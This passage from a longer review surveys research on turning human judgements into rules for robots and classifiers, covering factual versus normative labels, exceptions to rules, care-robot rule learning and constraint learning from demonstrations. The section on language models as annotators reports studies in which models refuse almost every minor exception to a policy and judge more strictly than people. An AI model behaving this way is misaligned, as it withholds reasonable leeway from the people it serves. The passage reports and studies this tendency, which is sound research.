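| Pets in an apartment building | Photos of dogs | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance |
| Online forum | Written comments | Negative remarks about race, religion and the like; threats; obscene language |

Each setting had 2,000 items, and 20 people in each group labelled every item. The factual group never saw the rule. They said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a violation whenever someone said yes to at least one. The normative group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. The rule depends only on the three features, so logically the two methods should give the same result.

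In all four settings, the factual group's answers produced more violations. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for outfits and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups differed significantly on 38% of the individual meals, and on 63% of the meals that divided the factual group itself, but on only 3.5% of the comments.

Part of this difference could come from the "at least one feature" rule. If people wrongly reported each absent feature 5% of the time, 14% of perfectly acceptable items would count as violations. But the normative group also reported fewer individual features, for 11 of the 12 features, so careless answers can't be the whole explanation. To test whether the factual group lacked context, Balagopalan and colleagues gave a third group context without the rule, telling them, for instance, that the dogs should not be out of place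 in small indoor spaces. This group's answers still differed from the normative group's. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the features before the verdict.

The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them on normative labels for new items. Classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged acceptable items more often. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. For the comments, switching to normative labels raised accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the factual labels and switching to a larger model raised it by 2.1%.

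A classifier trained on factual labels predicts more violations because it learns how often people say yes, and people say yes more often to the factual question than to the normative one. The test favours normative labels because it treats the annotators' verdicts as correct. That makes sense if the machine is supposed to reproduce human verdicts, but those verdicts alone can't establish what ought to count as a violation.

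### What the gap does to a distance

Suppose two groups of annotators watch videos of a robot passing patients without handing anything over. One group says whether the robot is near the patient, and the other says whether it is too close. Suppose the two groups' answers differ by 20 points, an invented figure set at the top of the range for the dogs and meals.

| Distance of the pass | Say "near" | Say "too close" |
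|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 90% | 70% |
| 1.0 m | 70% | 50% |
| 1.2 m | 50% | 30% |
| 1.4 m | 30% | 10% |

A program that puts the threshold where the annotators split evenly will learn 1.2 m from the factual labels and 1.0 m from the normative ones. If the robot makes 60 passes at distances spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.4 m, the factual threshold flags 40 and the normative threshold flags 20. By the annotators' own standard, the factual threshold wrongly prohibits the 20 extra passes, because most people would have allowed them if asked about the rule.

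The threshold shifts by the gap divided by the rate at which the share of yes answers changes with distance. Here that share falls by one point per centimetre, so a gap of 20 points moves the threshold by 20 cm. If people agreed more closely and the share fell by five points per centimetre, the same gap would move it by only 4 cm. The choice of question therefore matters most for terms that people disagree about.

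Subtracting 20 points from every factual label would not generally fix this, because the gap varies between rules and between items. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend at least testing a system on normative labels collected for its intended use, and suggest that fine-tuning it on such labels may help. For the robot, this means directly asking some people in the corridors where it will work whether it came too close.

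### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Balagopalan and colleagues think that annotators give the benefit of the doubt when they judge violations. Wrongly saying that a medium-sized dog breaks a building's ban on large dogs could harm someone, while calling the dog large is only a wrong description. If an annotator regards a false accusation as twice as bad as a missed violation, they should report a violation only when they are at least 67% sure. Someone who is 60% sure that the dog is large would call it large but say that it doesn't break the rule.

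This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, and it fits the pattern across the four settings poorly. The gap was smallest for outfits and comments, where annotators were judging something a person had worn or written, and largest for meals and dogs. Perhaps the photos of meals and dogs were more ambiguous.

If the explanation is right, normative labels already contain a ratio of harms that favours permission. A hospital that considers crowding a patient nine times as bad as a needless detour wants a ratio that favours prohibition, and it can't get this by copying the annotators' majority verdict. But annotators may be less forgiving towards a robot than towards a dog owner, or may give the patient the benefit of the doubt, and either could shrink or reverse the gap.

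Some newer datasets record facts and verdicts separately. For *NoRA* (2026), a benchmark built from first-person videos, annotators wrote five to ten facts about each scene and avoided loaded words such as "rude". They also listed missing facts that could change the decision, and usually assigned their reasons to one of seven categories, including proxemics, the use of personal space. Such records help show what a verdict depends on, but the experiment with dogs and dress codes suggests that verdicts should not be calculated from the facts.

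### When people accept a broken rule

People may agree that a robot came too close by ordinary standards and still think it did nothing wrong, for instance if a patient urgently needed what it was carrying. Awad and colleagues studied this kind of judgement using a more familiar rule, the one against cutting in line. They recruited 407 people online in 2020 and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each person imagined waiting at a deli, outside a single bathroom or at airport security, and said whether it was acceptable for someone to skip the line for various reasons.

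Respondents judged 25 scenarios about skipping a line. At the deli, one customer wants a refill of tap water, another wants to buy a second soda, and a third is diabetic and urgently needs sugar. At the airport, one traveller's flight leaves in 20 minutes and another's leaves in three hours. The share of respondents who approved varied by degrees from case to case, with no neat split between acceptable and unacceptable ones. A simple amendment to the rule, that people may skip the line unless they want what everyone else is waiting for, did not explain this pattern.

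Respondents also estimated how the line-cutting would affect the first, middle and last person in line, everyone in line combined, and the person cutting. They said how likely the situation was, and what would happen if everyone in it skipped the line. Their answers to this last question correlated most strongly with their moral judgements. The benefit to the person cutting had no clear effect. Judgements about the airport differed from those about the deli and the bathroom. These are correlations, so people may have rated a case's consequences as worse because they disapproved of it. However, the order of the questions made no detectable difference in any of the 25 scenarios.

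The formal model starts from a conditional preference network, which records what someone prefers in each set of circumstances. Awad and colleagues give the example of John, who never lets anyone cut in at the airport. Elsewhere he allows it if he is on time himself, but not if he is running late. Writing ≻ for "is preferred to", John's preferences are

- *airport: refuse ≻ allow*
- *elsewhere, on time: allow ≻ refuse*
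- *elsewhere, late: refuse ≻ allow*.

A network like this links circumstances directly to preferences. Awad and colleagues added a middle layer for people's estimates of the consequences, and called the result a SEP-net, for scenario, evaluation and preference. The place can affect the verdict directly, which represents quickly applying a rule. It can also affect the verdict through the estimates, which represents slower thinking about whether to make an exception.

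The simpler version of the model first sorts each estimate into one of four bands. For each combination of place, reason and band, it finds the majority verdict in the training data, then combines these verdicts by another majority count. It predicted 78.7% of individual judgements correctly. XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, scored the same, although the paper presents the model as better than standard machine learning. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that about 42% of the judgements approved of cutting in, so always predicting "no" would have been right about 58% of the time.

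### Exceptions are harder to fit than thresholds

A learner can use labels for some distances to predict how people will judge a new one. If they accept 1.2 m and reject 0.8 m, it can make a reasonable guess about 1.0 m. Reasons don't fall on a scale like this, so labels for tap water and an oven repair are little help in predicting how people will judge a forgotten jacket. The fitted version of the SEP-net looks up each reason in its training data, so it can predict how a new person will judge any of the 25 reasons it has seen, but it can't do this for a new reason.

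The middle layer could provide a way around this problem, because estimates of consequences do lie on scales. Annotators could estimate how much a patient would lose if the robot kept its distance, and what would happen if every robot with the same reason came as close. A program could then fit a threshold for when the exception applies, and use it for reasons nobody listed. Someone would still need to estimate the consequences for each new reason, and Awad and colleagues did not test whether their model extends to new reasons in this way.

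Disagreement about what counts as a handover is also harder to settle than disagreement about distance. If half the annotators want 0.9 m and half want 1.1 m, a hospital can choose 1.0 m, which is close to what everyone wanted. There may be no such compromise when annotators split evenly on whether an unrequested cup of tea counts as a handover.

People also make exceptions for tiny breaches of a clear limit. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave 303 people six scenarios in which following a policy strictly might be unreasonable. When a friend had set a $10 limit on flour for a birthday cake, 92% would have bought it for $10.01. Sixty per cent approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted radius, but 91% refused one 15 miles outside. So if annotators know that the robot's limit is 1 m, many may label a pass at 0.99 m as acceptable. A threshold fitted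 to their labels would then be below 1 m, and showing them this new threshold in a second round could lower it again.

### Language models as annotators

Language models now do much of the labelling once done by people, and several studies have found them stricter than people. DiSorbo and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on their scenarios. Each scenario had ten degrees of severity, making 60 cases. The models refused almost every exception, however small. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 cases, and Google's, the most flexible, did so in 48. Telling models to reason from an ethical theory did little to bring their decisions closer to people's. Training them on people's decisions together with their explanations worked much better, and just 50 such examples also made OpenAI's models more human-like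 in unrelated scenarios.

*The Culture Within* (2026) compared how people and two language models judged whether an answer followed a documented norm of a particular country. Human annotators judged that it did in 59% of cases, and the models in about 49%. The models' judgments matched the human ones about 86% of the time, and in roughly six out of seven disagreements the model was stricter. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) reports that models also overestimate how punitively people respond to norm violations.

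The wording of the task affects models too. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that models' ratings of violations depended on both the text of a rule and its purpose, as people's do. The ratings also shifted when the system prompt or the labels on the rating scale changed.

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, November 2026) shows that a model's verdict on one rule can depend on which other rules are in the prompt. Six language models judged 500 conversations against 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour, once with each rule on its own and once with all 57 together. Depending on the model, 65 to 79% of the rules got significantly different verdicts, and nearly all the changes were towards leniency when the models saw the full list. In one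 conversation, an AI system told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and advised trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when it saw all 57 rules.

The researchers also compared each model's overall verdict on a set of rules with its separate verdicts on the individual rules. These conflicted in roughly 10 to 30% of conversations with two rules, and in 40 to 80% with all 57. Some of this increase could come from errors adding up over more checks. If a model wrongly reported a violation in 1% of its separate checks, 57 checks would produce at least one false alarm 44% of the time. But this can't explain why verdicts on individual rules changed. Making the models go through the rules one by one helped three of them and made two worse. Training a model for consistency and rewriting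 the rules each reduced the conflicts substantially.

A robot team that used such a model to label videos might therefore get a larger distance threshold by showing it only the distance rule than by including the hospital's whole code of conduct. None of these studies repeats the comparison by Balagopalan and colleagues with models in place of people. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) has a similar form, giving models descriptive and normative versions of the same 697 scenarios, but its descriptive version asks which of two people is more likely to get something, not whether a feature named in a rule is present.

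### What is lost by averaging

A dataset often stores only one label per item, usually the majority's. In the invented corridor data, the majority label puts the threshold at 1.0 m. A team that wants 90% coverage needs 1.4 m, and it can find that figure only if it has kept the full distribution of votes.

Preserving the distribution of judgments requires enough labels per item. If 10% of people find a pass too close, three annotators will all approve it 73% of the time, and the labels will show no disagreement. With 20 annotators, this happens 12% of the time. Balagopalan and colleagues note that many large, widely used datasets have only a handful of labels per item.

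It also helps to record who gave each label, because an even split could mean that everyone is unsure, or that half the annotators are consistently strict and the other half consistently relaxed. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that individual annotators have recurring habits, so some disagreement reflects stable differences between people. Some of it is noise, though. In data that *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined, about 13% of annotators gave inconsistent harm scores to prompts that meant the same thing. Showing annotators a few of the same passes twice would help separate stable differences from noise, which matters because a robot should probably allow for patients who always want more room, but not for labelling mistakes.

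Detailed instructions can remove much of the disagreement. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) describes an experiment in which three groups of 20 people labelled 200 online posts as hateful or not. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.20 in the group that gave personal opinions and 0.78 in the group that followed detailed guidelines. It was 0.15 in the group that had only a short definition of hate speech, whose members tended to disagree with each other about the same posts as members of the opinion group did.

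A one-line rule about not coming too close is much like that short definition, so annotators given only the rule will probably apply their own standards. Detailed guidelines would make them agree, but the threshold would then mostly reflect the views of whoever wrote the guidelines. That may be what a hospital wants if its ethics committee has settled the matter, but it is a poor way to find out what patients think. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators don't usually record which guideline they used for each item, so later readers can't trace a label back to the instruction behind it.

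Even a detailed policy leaves hard cases open. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) examined posts on which two AI models had reached different decisions under the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers independently chose the better decision for each post, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.27).

### Who is asked

All the annotators in the experiment with dogs and dress codes lived in the United States or Canada and worked on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Balagopalan and colleagues warn that such workers may disagree with each other less than the general population does, and that verdicts probably vary between groups, cultures and periods. *EgoNormia* (2025), the benchmark from which *NoRA* took its seven categories, tests whether AI models understand norms of physical behaviour. Its main labels come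 from 90 people, all in the United States.

For the robot, it matters whether an annotator is a patient or an onlooker, as well as what their nationality is. Someone watching a video can't feel how close the robot is or hear it coming up from behind, as a patient in bed could. Their labels show what onlookers consider acceptable, which is useful for judging whether the robot's behaviour would offend visitors. A threshold meant to protect patients needs labels from patients, including those who find it hard to take part in a survey.

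## Robots and simulated agents that learn limits from people

Once people have given their judgements, a program has to turn them into a rule that a robot can follow. Researchers have been building such programs since the mid-2000s. Some programs start with a rule that people have mostly written and only learn how to balance its parts, while others also work out the form of the rule from little more than recordings of behaviour.

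### Weighing duties from ethicists' verdicts

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson were among the first to have a program learn an ethical principle from examples. They started from W. D. Ross's view that people have several duties, any of which can give way to a stronger one. Ross's theory has no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a particular case, and the Andersons wanted a program to learn one from cases that ethicists agree on.

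Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen built a medical adviser called MedEthEx around a single dilemma. A patient has refused a treatment, and the health worker who recommended it must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are to respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm and do good. Each option gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. The program subtracts one option's scores from the other's and learns how large the differences must be for the first option to be better.

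As an example with invented numbers, suppose trying again scores +1 for avoiding harm and accepting the refusal scores −1, a difference of 2. If the program has learned that a difference of at least 1 is enough, this counts in favour of trying again. The program therefore learns a set of thresholds, but on scales of duty instead of distance.

This scheme allows only 18 cases. The Andersons gave the program the right answers to four of them and reversed the options to produce four wrong answers. From these, it learned that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve any harm or a severe loss of benefit. This principle gave the right answer in the other 14 cases. As far as the Andersons knew, nobody had stated it before.

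Learning this from four cases is an achievement, but people had already made many of the moral judgments. They had chosen the duties and the scale, and had decided how autonomous each refusal was and how bad the harm would be. "Fully autonomous" is at least as open to interpretation as "too close".

The Andersons then used the same principle in EthEl, a prototype that reminds older people to take their medicine. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do, how much good the medicine does, and how many hours pass before the harm occurs or the benefit disappears. As time passes, the scores for staying silent get worse, and EthEl reminds the patient once the principle favours a reminder. If the patient keeps ignoring the reminders, EthEl eventually notifies the doctor.

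EthEl converts a moral threshold into a time. If the threshold is one point of harm and two points build up steadily over eight hours, the reminder comes after four hours; if they build up over two hours, it comes after one hour. The Andersons considered it safe to reuse a principle about refused treatment because reminders involve the same three duties. They left a comparison with a trained ethicist's decisions for future work.

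### A care robot's rule from six cases

The Andersons' programs use inductive logic programming (ILP), a family of methods for learning logical rules from examples. The user supplies background facts, cases in which a conclusion is true, cases in which it is false, and a list of conditions that the rule may contain. The program searches for a rule that yields all the true conclusions and none of the false ones. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, recommend ILP for ethics because people can read the learned rules and because it needs few examples, which is useful where judged cases are scarce.

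Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri (2022), in *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior*, give an example in which a care home resident named Carla asks a robot called Hal to take some insulin for her from another resident, Dave. Hal asks its human teacher, who points out that this would harm Dave if he is diabetic. Hal learns from six cases that the teacher has judged. The teacher considers taking the insulin acceptable in the three cases where Hal has a record that the owner is not diabetic, and unethical in the three where Hal has no record either way.

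The program finds a rule in three steps.

1. It lists the verdicts that the rule has to explain, which are the three cases of "unethical".
2. For each one, it collects every condition on the user's list that was true at the time. Here it finds the same condition each time: the records do not say that this person is not diabetic. It replaces the particular person and time with variables, so that the condition can apply to anyone.
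3. It looks for the simplest rule built from these conditions that covers the three unethical cases and none of the acceptable ones.

The learned rule is that taking someone's insulin is unethical unless the person is recorded as not diabetic. People wrote the list of possible conditions and gave the verdicts, and the program learned which condition matters.

This rule is cautious, because Hal won't take insulin from anyone whose health is unknown. The caution comes from how the facts were recorded. In this kind of logic, "not" means that a fact is missing from the records, and the records happened to list people who are not diabetic. If they had listed diabetics instead, the program would probably have learned that taking someone's insulin is wrong only if that person is known to be diabetic, and Hal could have taken it from anyone whose health was unknown.

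Something similar happens in the paper's other example, where Hal learns when not to help residents leave their rooms during the COVID-19 pandemic. The records there list people who tested positive, and the learned rule forbids outings only for them, so an untested resident may go out. The two rules treat missing information in opposite ways, although nobody chose this. The second rule also doesn't specify how long a positive test counts, even though Hal later refuses to take a resident to the gym because she tested positive two days earlier.

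The list of conditions also limits which rules can be learned. In the insulin example, the list contained only "not diabetic" and its negation, so no set of verdicts could have taught Hal to ask Dave's permission. ILP might be a good way for the corridor robot to learn exceptions such as handovers, if someone has listed the features that could define them. Both care-home examples are demonstrations on paper, and no robot has tried out the rules.

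### Asking what is allowed in each room

A robot can also ask about its limits before it runs into a difficult case. Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, drove Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels, through ten places on a university campus: two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens. In each, Pepper guessed the type of room from its camera images, and a person typed the correct answer. Pepper then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about what it was allowed to do there. The possible actions were talking loudly, talking quietly, being quiet, listening, watching through its camera and walking around.

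People listed the actions and chose the type of room as the context. Pepper learned which actions are permitted in each context and how certain each permission is. For each norm, it keeps an interval between 0 and 1. The lower end measures how strongly the answers support the permission, and the upper end measures how plausible they leave it. A first answer of "yes" gives [1, 1], and "no" gives [0, 0].

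In the first library, the person said that talking quietly was not permitted, so the interval was [0, 0]. In the second, Pepper was told that it was permitted and widened the interval to [0, 0.5]. The new interval no longer ruled out quiet talking in libraries, but it still gave no firm support for it.

For quiet talking in kitchens, the final interval was [0.5, 1], presumably because the "yes" came first. If so, the same two answers produce different intervals depending on their order. If a robot talked only where the lower end was at least 0.5, whether it talked in libraries would then depend on which library it had visited first.

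The intervals also make Pepper look more certain than it should be. Of the 24 norms it learned, 18 ended up at [0, 0] or [1, 1]. If Pepper used all three of its questions in every place, it must have asked about exactly six norms twice, the six whose intervals show conflicting answers. Every norm that appears certain would then rest on a single answer. It would be safer to start from [0, 1], which represents complete ignorance. A "yes" trusted at 80% would then give [0.8, 1].

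Pepper correctly identified four of the five new types of place and four of the five it had seen before. Misidentifying a place could matter because Pepper learned that loud talking is fine in kitchens but forbidden in offices. Watching is forbidden in bathrooms, but Pepper has to film for about half a minute to recognize that it is in one. Ayub and Wagner did not use these norms to choose Pepper's actions, leaving that for future work.

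### Learning who owns what

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that acts on what it learns. It runs on Baxter, a two-armed robot, and its rules have the form "forbid throwing away an object if someone owns it". People wrote this format and the set of conditions a rule can use, which includes an object's owner, colour and location. The robot learns which conditions make an action forbidden and who owns each object.

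When someone stops Baxter by saying "No Baxter, that's mine!", the system concludes that this person owns the object, that Baxter must not throw it away, and that the person's ownership is the reason. If people only permit or forbid actions on particular objects, the system has to find the reason itself. For a newly forbidden object, it starts with a rule that forbids the action on everything and adds conditions until the rule forbids as few permitted objects as possible. If someone later allows an action that a rule forbids, the system adds an exception to the rule.

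People can also tell the system a rule directly. It assumes that they leave out details but do not mean something broader than what they said. "Don't touch my stuff" may mean "don't touch my stuff while I'm using it", but it seldom means "don't touch anybody's stuff". The system therefore narrows the rule if earlier permissions conflict with it.

Ownership is often uncertain, so the rules use probabilities. If the robot Baxter estimates a 75% probability that a wallet belongs to someone, its learned rule against throwing away owned objects applies to the wallet with a strength of 0.75. Baxter follows the rule if this strength is above a threshold that the user has set.

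A robot can also learn about ownership from a prohibition. Suppose Baxter thinks there is a 30% chance that a block has an owner, and its only rule against throwing things away covers owned objects. Before anyone speaks, the chance that throwing the block away is forbidden is also 30%. When someone forbids it, Bayes' theorem gives *1 × 0.3 / 0.3 = 1*, so Baxter concludes that the block has an owner. But if the block is red and another rule already forbids throwing away red objects, the prohibition was certain anyway, so the estimate of ownership stays at 30%.

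A prohibition that conflicts with the system's rules could mean either that its beliefs about owners are wrong or that the rules are incomplete. Tan and colleagues let the system learn new rules only if more than 10% of the instructions conflict with the existing rules. Otherwise, it revises its beliefs about owners. They chose 10% as a rule of thumb because they had no principled way to weigh the two explanations.

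The simulations used to test the learning had 20 coloured blocks and three people, who each owned five blocks. The learner had to discover three rules: do not throw away owned blocks, do not pick up blocks that belong to the second person, and do not collect red blocks.

| Share of blocks with known permissions | Accuracy when owners are certain | Accuracy when owners are uncertain |
|---|---|---|
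| 100% | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| 25% | 78.7% | 76.1% |

With permissions for a quarter of the blocks, the learned rules were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 58.3% for a system that allowed everything. Yet Tan and colleagues found that the learned rules often differed considerably in meaning from the true ones. This could easily happen here because each person's blocks lay close together, so a rule about a region of the table could give nearly the same answers as a rule about an owner. We therefore can't tell from the accuracy which kind of rule the robot learned, and a rule about a region would fail as soon as somebody moved a block.

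In another test, the system had to clear the table and received a correction after every mistake. It made an average of 6.3 mistakes while throwing away 20 blocks, whereas a system that never learned would have made 15. Because the rules are readable, people can also replace a wrong rule by stating the right one.

A demonstration with the real robot shows a different weakness. A second person told Baxter to throw away an object that belonged to the first, and Baxter refused. When the second person claimed to be the object's only owner, Baxter threw it away. The rule was fine, but anyone could get around it by falsely claiming ownership.

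### Shortcuts that nobody takes

Questions and reprimands take up people's time, and people often cannot put their limits into words. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, give an example similar to the "too close" rule. Someone guiding a robot may keep it a certain distance from obstacles without ever stating that distance, which may depend on whether the obstacles are glass or metal, how crowded they are and what the person prefers. Constraint learning tries to infer such limits from demonstrations.

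Like Zhang's method, described earlier, Peng and Billard's method assumes that a shortcut is probably forbidden if it would have served the demonstrators' goal better and none of them took it. This only shows that some part of the shortcut is forbidden, not which part. Most of a shortcut past a patient's bed may cross acceptable floor. To find the forbidden part, the program first picks out the points on the shortcuts that are far from everything in the demonstrations and treats them as forbidden. It then trains a neural network to separate these points from the ones the demonstrators visited. The robot plans new shortcuts around the learned boundary, and the process repeats.

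Someone has to choose how far a point must be from every demonstration before the program counts it as forbidden. Suppose the closest porter passed 0.9 m from the patient and the setting is 20 cm. Points closer than 0.7 m to the patient are then forbidden, and the learned limit could end up anywhere between 0.7 and 0.9 m. With a setting of 40 cm, it could be as low as 0.5 m, though an extra step in the method can narrow this range. With a setting of zero, almost everything that the demonstrators did not visit becomes forbidden. Peng and Billard describe the setting as the user's belief about the size of the forbidden region and admit that it can be tricky to choose.

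In constraint learning, people specify the goal, the features that the limit may depend on, and certain settings, and the program learns where the limit lies.

### Penalties instead of prohibitions

People sometimes break a rule for a good reason, such as speeding in an emergency. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) therefore presents a way to learn soft constraints, which penalize violations instead of forbidding them. The method assumes that the probability of a demonstrator choosing a path grows exponentially with the path's total reward, so one more point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The method predicts how often demonstrators will enter each place and raises the penalty wherever they enter less often than predicted.

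Glazier and colleagues tested this on a grid of 81 squares. The agent loses 4 points for a straight move and about 5.7 for a diagonal one, and earns 10 for reaching the goal. It loses another 50 for entering a constrained square, making a constrained move or stepping on a constrained colour. The program is given the ordinary deductions and has to find the 50-point penalties. In most of the tests, one move in ten fails and sends the agent in a random direction.

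The size of a penalty determines how much an agent should sacrifice its goal to follow a rule. Since each straight move loses 4 points, an agent should make up to 12 extra moves to avoid a penalty of 50, but not 13. For a hospital robot, the penalty would determine how much delay to accept to avoid crowding someone. An engineer sets the same ratio of harms when choosing a coverage level, but here the program infers it from the demonstrators' behaviour. The inferred ratio shows how the demonstrators traded delay against crowding, and a hospital may want its robot to trade them differently.

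With 100 demonstrations, the method almost never added constraints that did not exist. When Glazier and colleagues converted its penalties into strict prohibitions, it performed as well as or better than an earlier method that learns only prohibitions. They also reused the learned penalties in 50 grids with different layouts. An agent that started with these penalties and then saw 50 new demonstrations learned faster and earned more reward than one that started without them.

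Glazier and colleagues did not count the constraints that the program missed. They considered that number a misleading measure of the method, because demonstrations contain no information about a forbidden square if no reasonable path goes near it. That is fair as long as the robot has the same starting points and goals as the demonstrators. If someone sends it elsewhere, each missed constraint can lead it to treat something forbidden as allowed, and a good score on false prohibitions does not rule this out.

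### Limits that depend on what happened before

Some limits depend on the order of events. For example, a robot may have to stay out of a patient's room until a nurse has opened the door. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns such rules in a temporal logic closely related to signal temporal logic. Unlike programs that fill in the blanks of a template, it learns the form of the rule as well as its numbers. People supply the measured quantities, the logical operators and the reward for the task.

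The method alternates between two programs. The first proposes a rule that fits all the demonstrations and rules out as many of the agent's earlier attempts as possible. It searches for such rules with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best formulas from a population, swaps parts between them and makes random changes. The second program trains the agent to earn as much reward as it can under the proposed rule. If the agent finds a new way to outdo the demonstrators, its attempts become bad examples for the next round. Cho and colleagues ran four or five rounds for each task.

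In the first task, an agent had to reach a goal while staying more than 0.2 units from red regions. It also had to stay more than 0.25 units from blue regions until it came within 0.08 units of a green one. From 20 demonstrations, ILCL recovered nearly correct distances of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081, but its formula combined the conditions slightly differently. Under the usual reading of "until", the formula would place no limits on an agent that starts next to a green region, even near red ones. This gap would go unnoticed unless someone tested that starting position.

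Cho and colleagues then tested the learned rules in new surroundings. The table shows how often agents that obeyed an example of a learned rule still broke the true rule.

| Task | True rule | Runs that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| First navigation task | Avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 1.3% |
| Second navigation task | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 18.5% |
| Wiping a surface | Press hard enough between two points and avoid contact elsewhere | 0% |
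| Inserting a peg | Keep the peg touching the hole and the gripper during the relevant stages | 11.2% |

The 7.8% average excludes runs in which the agent disobeyed the learned rule. Across all runs in new surroundings, agents broke the true rule for inserting a peg 63.3% of the time. Cho and colleagues attribute this partly to their training method, which lets the agent trade some obedience for reward, and partly to strict counting, since a single moment of violation makes the whole run count as one. The violations were very small on average, but most came from agents not following the learned rule, which a more accurate rule would not have fixed.

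The five methods compared with ILCL did much worse. Three of them learn limits that ignore the order of events, and two imitate the demonstrators by inferring goals and subgoals. In new surroundings, their agents broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of runs. The one exception was an imitation method that had a modest violation rate for wiping, but its agent often got stuck at the starting point.

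A real robot arm also used the learned rule for inserting pegs. The rule came from simulated holes tilted by at most 10 degrees, but the arm used it to insert pegs into holes tilted by 90, 60 and −25 degrees. The arm needed four hours of practice on each new hole to learn how to act under the rule.

### When demonstrations mislead

In these experiments, the researchers knew the true limits, and the demonstrations respected them. Real demonstrators can depart from the assumptions in at least three ways.

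The people a robot learns from may share a habit. If all the porters in a hospital keep to the right, even when the left is shorter, a program trained on recordings of them may infer that the left side is forbidden. More recordings of the same porters will only strengthen this inference. The robot could then squeeze past a patient on the right while the left half of the corridor is empty.

Demonstrators may also take a detour for another reason, as the porter in the earlier example did to greet a colleague. All three methods require knowing the demonstrators' goal, and Glazier and colleagues list relaxing this requirement as future work.

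Finally, demonstrators may break the rule, which affects the methods very differently. Peng and Billard's program treats every point in a demonstration as permitted, so one careless porter loosens the learned limit, as happens with the tightest fit. ILCL gives a candidate rule a score of zero if even one demonstration breaks it, so one careless run among 20 eliminates the true rule, however well it explains the other 19.

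Soft constraints tolerate violations better, but a single violation can still change the result a great deal. Suppose demonstrators can choose between only two routes, one through a square with a penalty of 50 and a detour that loses 8 more points before the penalty is counted. They should almost never enter the square. If one demonstrator in a hundred does so by mistake, the detour is 99 times as common as the direct route, and the estimated penalty is *8 + ln 99*, about 12.6. An agent with this penalty would make at most three extra moves to avoid the square, instead of 12.

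A robot could often resolve by asking a person what further demonstrations cannot settle. For example, after inferring that the left side of the corridor is off limits, it could ask a porter whether it may go there, much as Pepper asks about talking in libraries. The robot would then be using constraint learning to find out which questions are worth asking.

### Obligations from comparisons

Comparisons can help when nobody can give a good demonstration, because people can often tell which of two attempts is better even if they couldn't do the task well themselves. But a ranking doesn't establish what the robot is obliged to do, since passing a person at 0.7 m may be better than passing at 0.5 m even though both are too close.

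Dominance act utilitarianism is one way to derive obligations from rankings. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer, 2020) uses this logic to state what self-driving cars ought to do. Each way that events could unfold has a value. One action dominates another if its results are at least as good whatever everyone else does, and better in at least one case. Roughly, an agent ought to do whatever all its undominated actions have in common.

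A robot at a doorway can either wait or squeeze past a patient, who may stand still or step forward. If the patient steps forward, waiting is clearly better. If the patient stands still, a person might prefer the robot to squeeze past and save time. Then neither action dominates the other by being better in both cases, so the robot has no obligation to wait. But if people say that waiting is better even when the patient stands still, waiting dominates, and the robot ought to wait. These two comparisons determine whether the robot ought to wait, without anyone having to assign numbers to the outcomes.

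The designers of such a system still have to list the possible actions and everything that others might do. If the list leaves out a third action, such as taking another corridor, the robot may be obliged to take the better of two bad options. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) provides algorithms that check whether a system has a given obligation. It proposes two next steps: adjusting the values automatically until a desired obligation follows, and learning an agent's obligations by observing its behaviour.

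### A drone with written limits and a learned margin

Learning can also improve a distance rule without changing the distance people set. In *The Constitutional Controller*, Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2025) describe a small drone that plans its flights using written rules, which they call its constitution. In their test area, the drone had to fly back and forth between two landing sites without passing over red blocks. It also had to stay more than 0.1 m away from yellow blocks and fly slower than 0.8 m/s above green ones. People wrote all these limits by hand.

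Kohaut and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how far the drone would stray from its intended position, based on its speed, heading and flight controller settings. The training data came from test flights, where they compared the drone's intended and actual positions. They call this prediction the drone's "self-doubt". For each planned position, the program calculates the chance that the drone would comply with the rules, given all the places it might end up.

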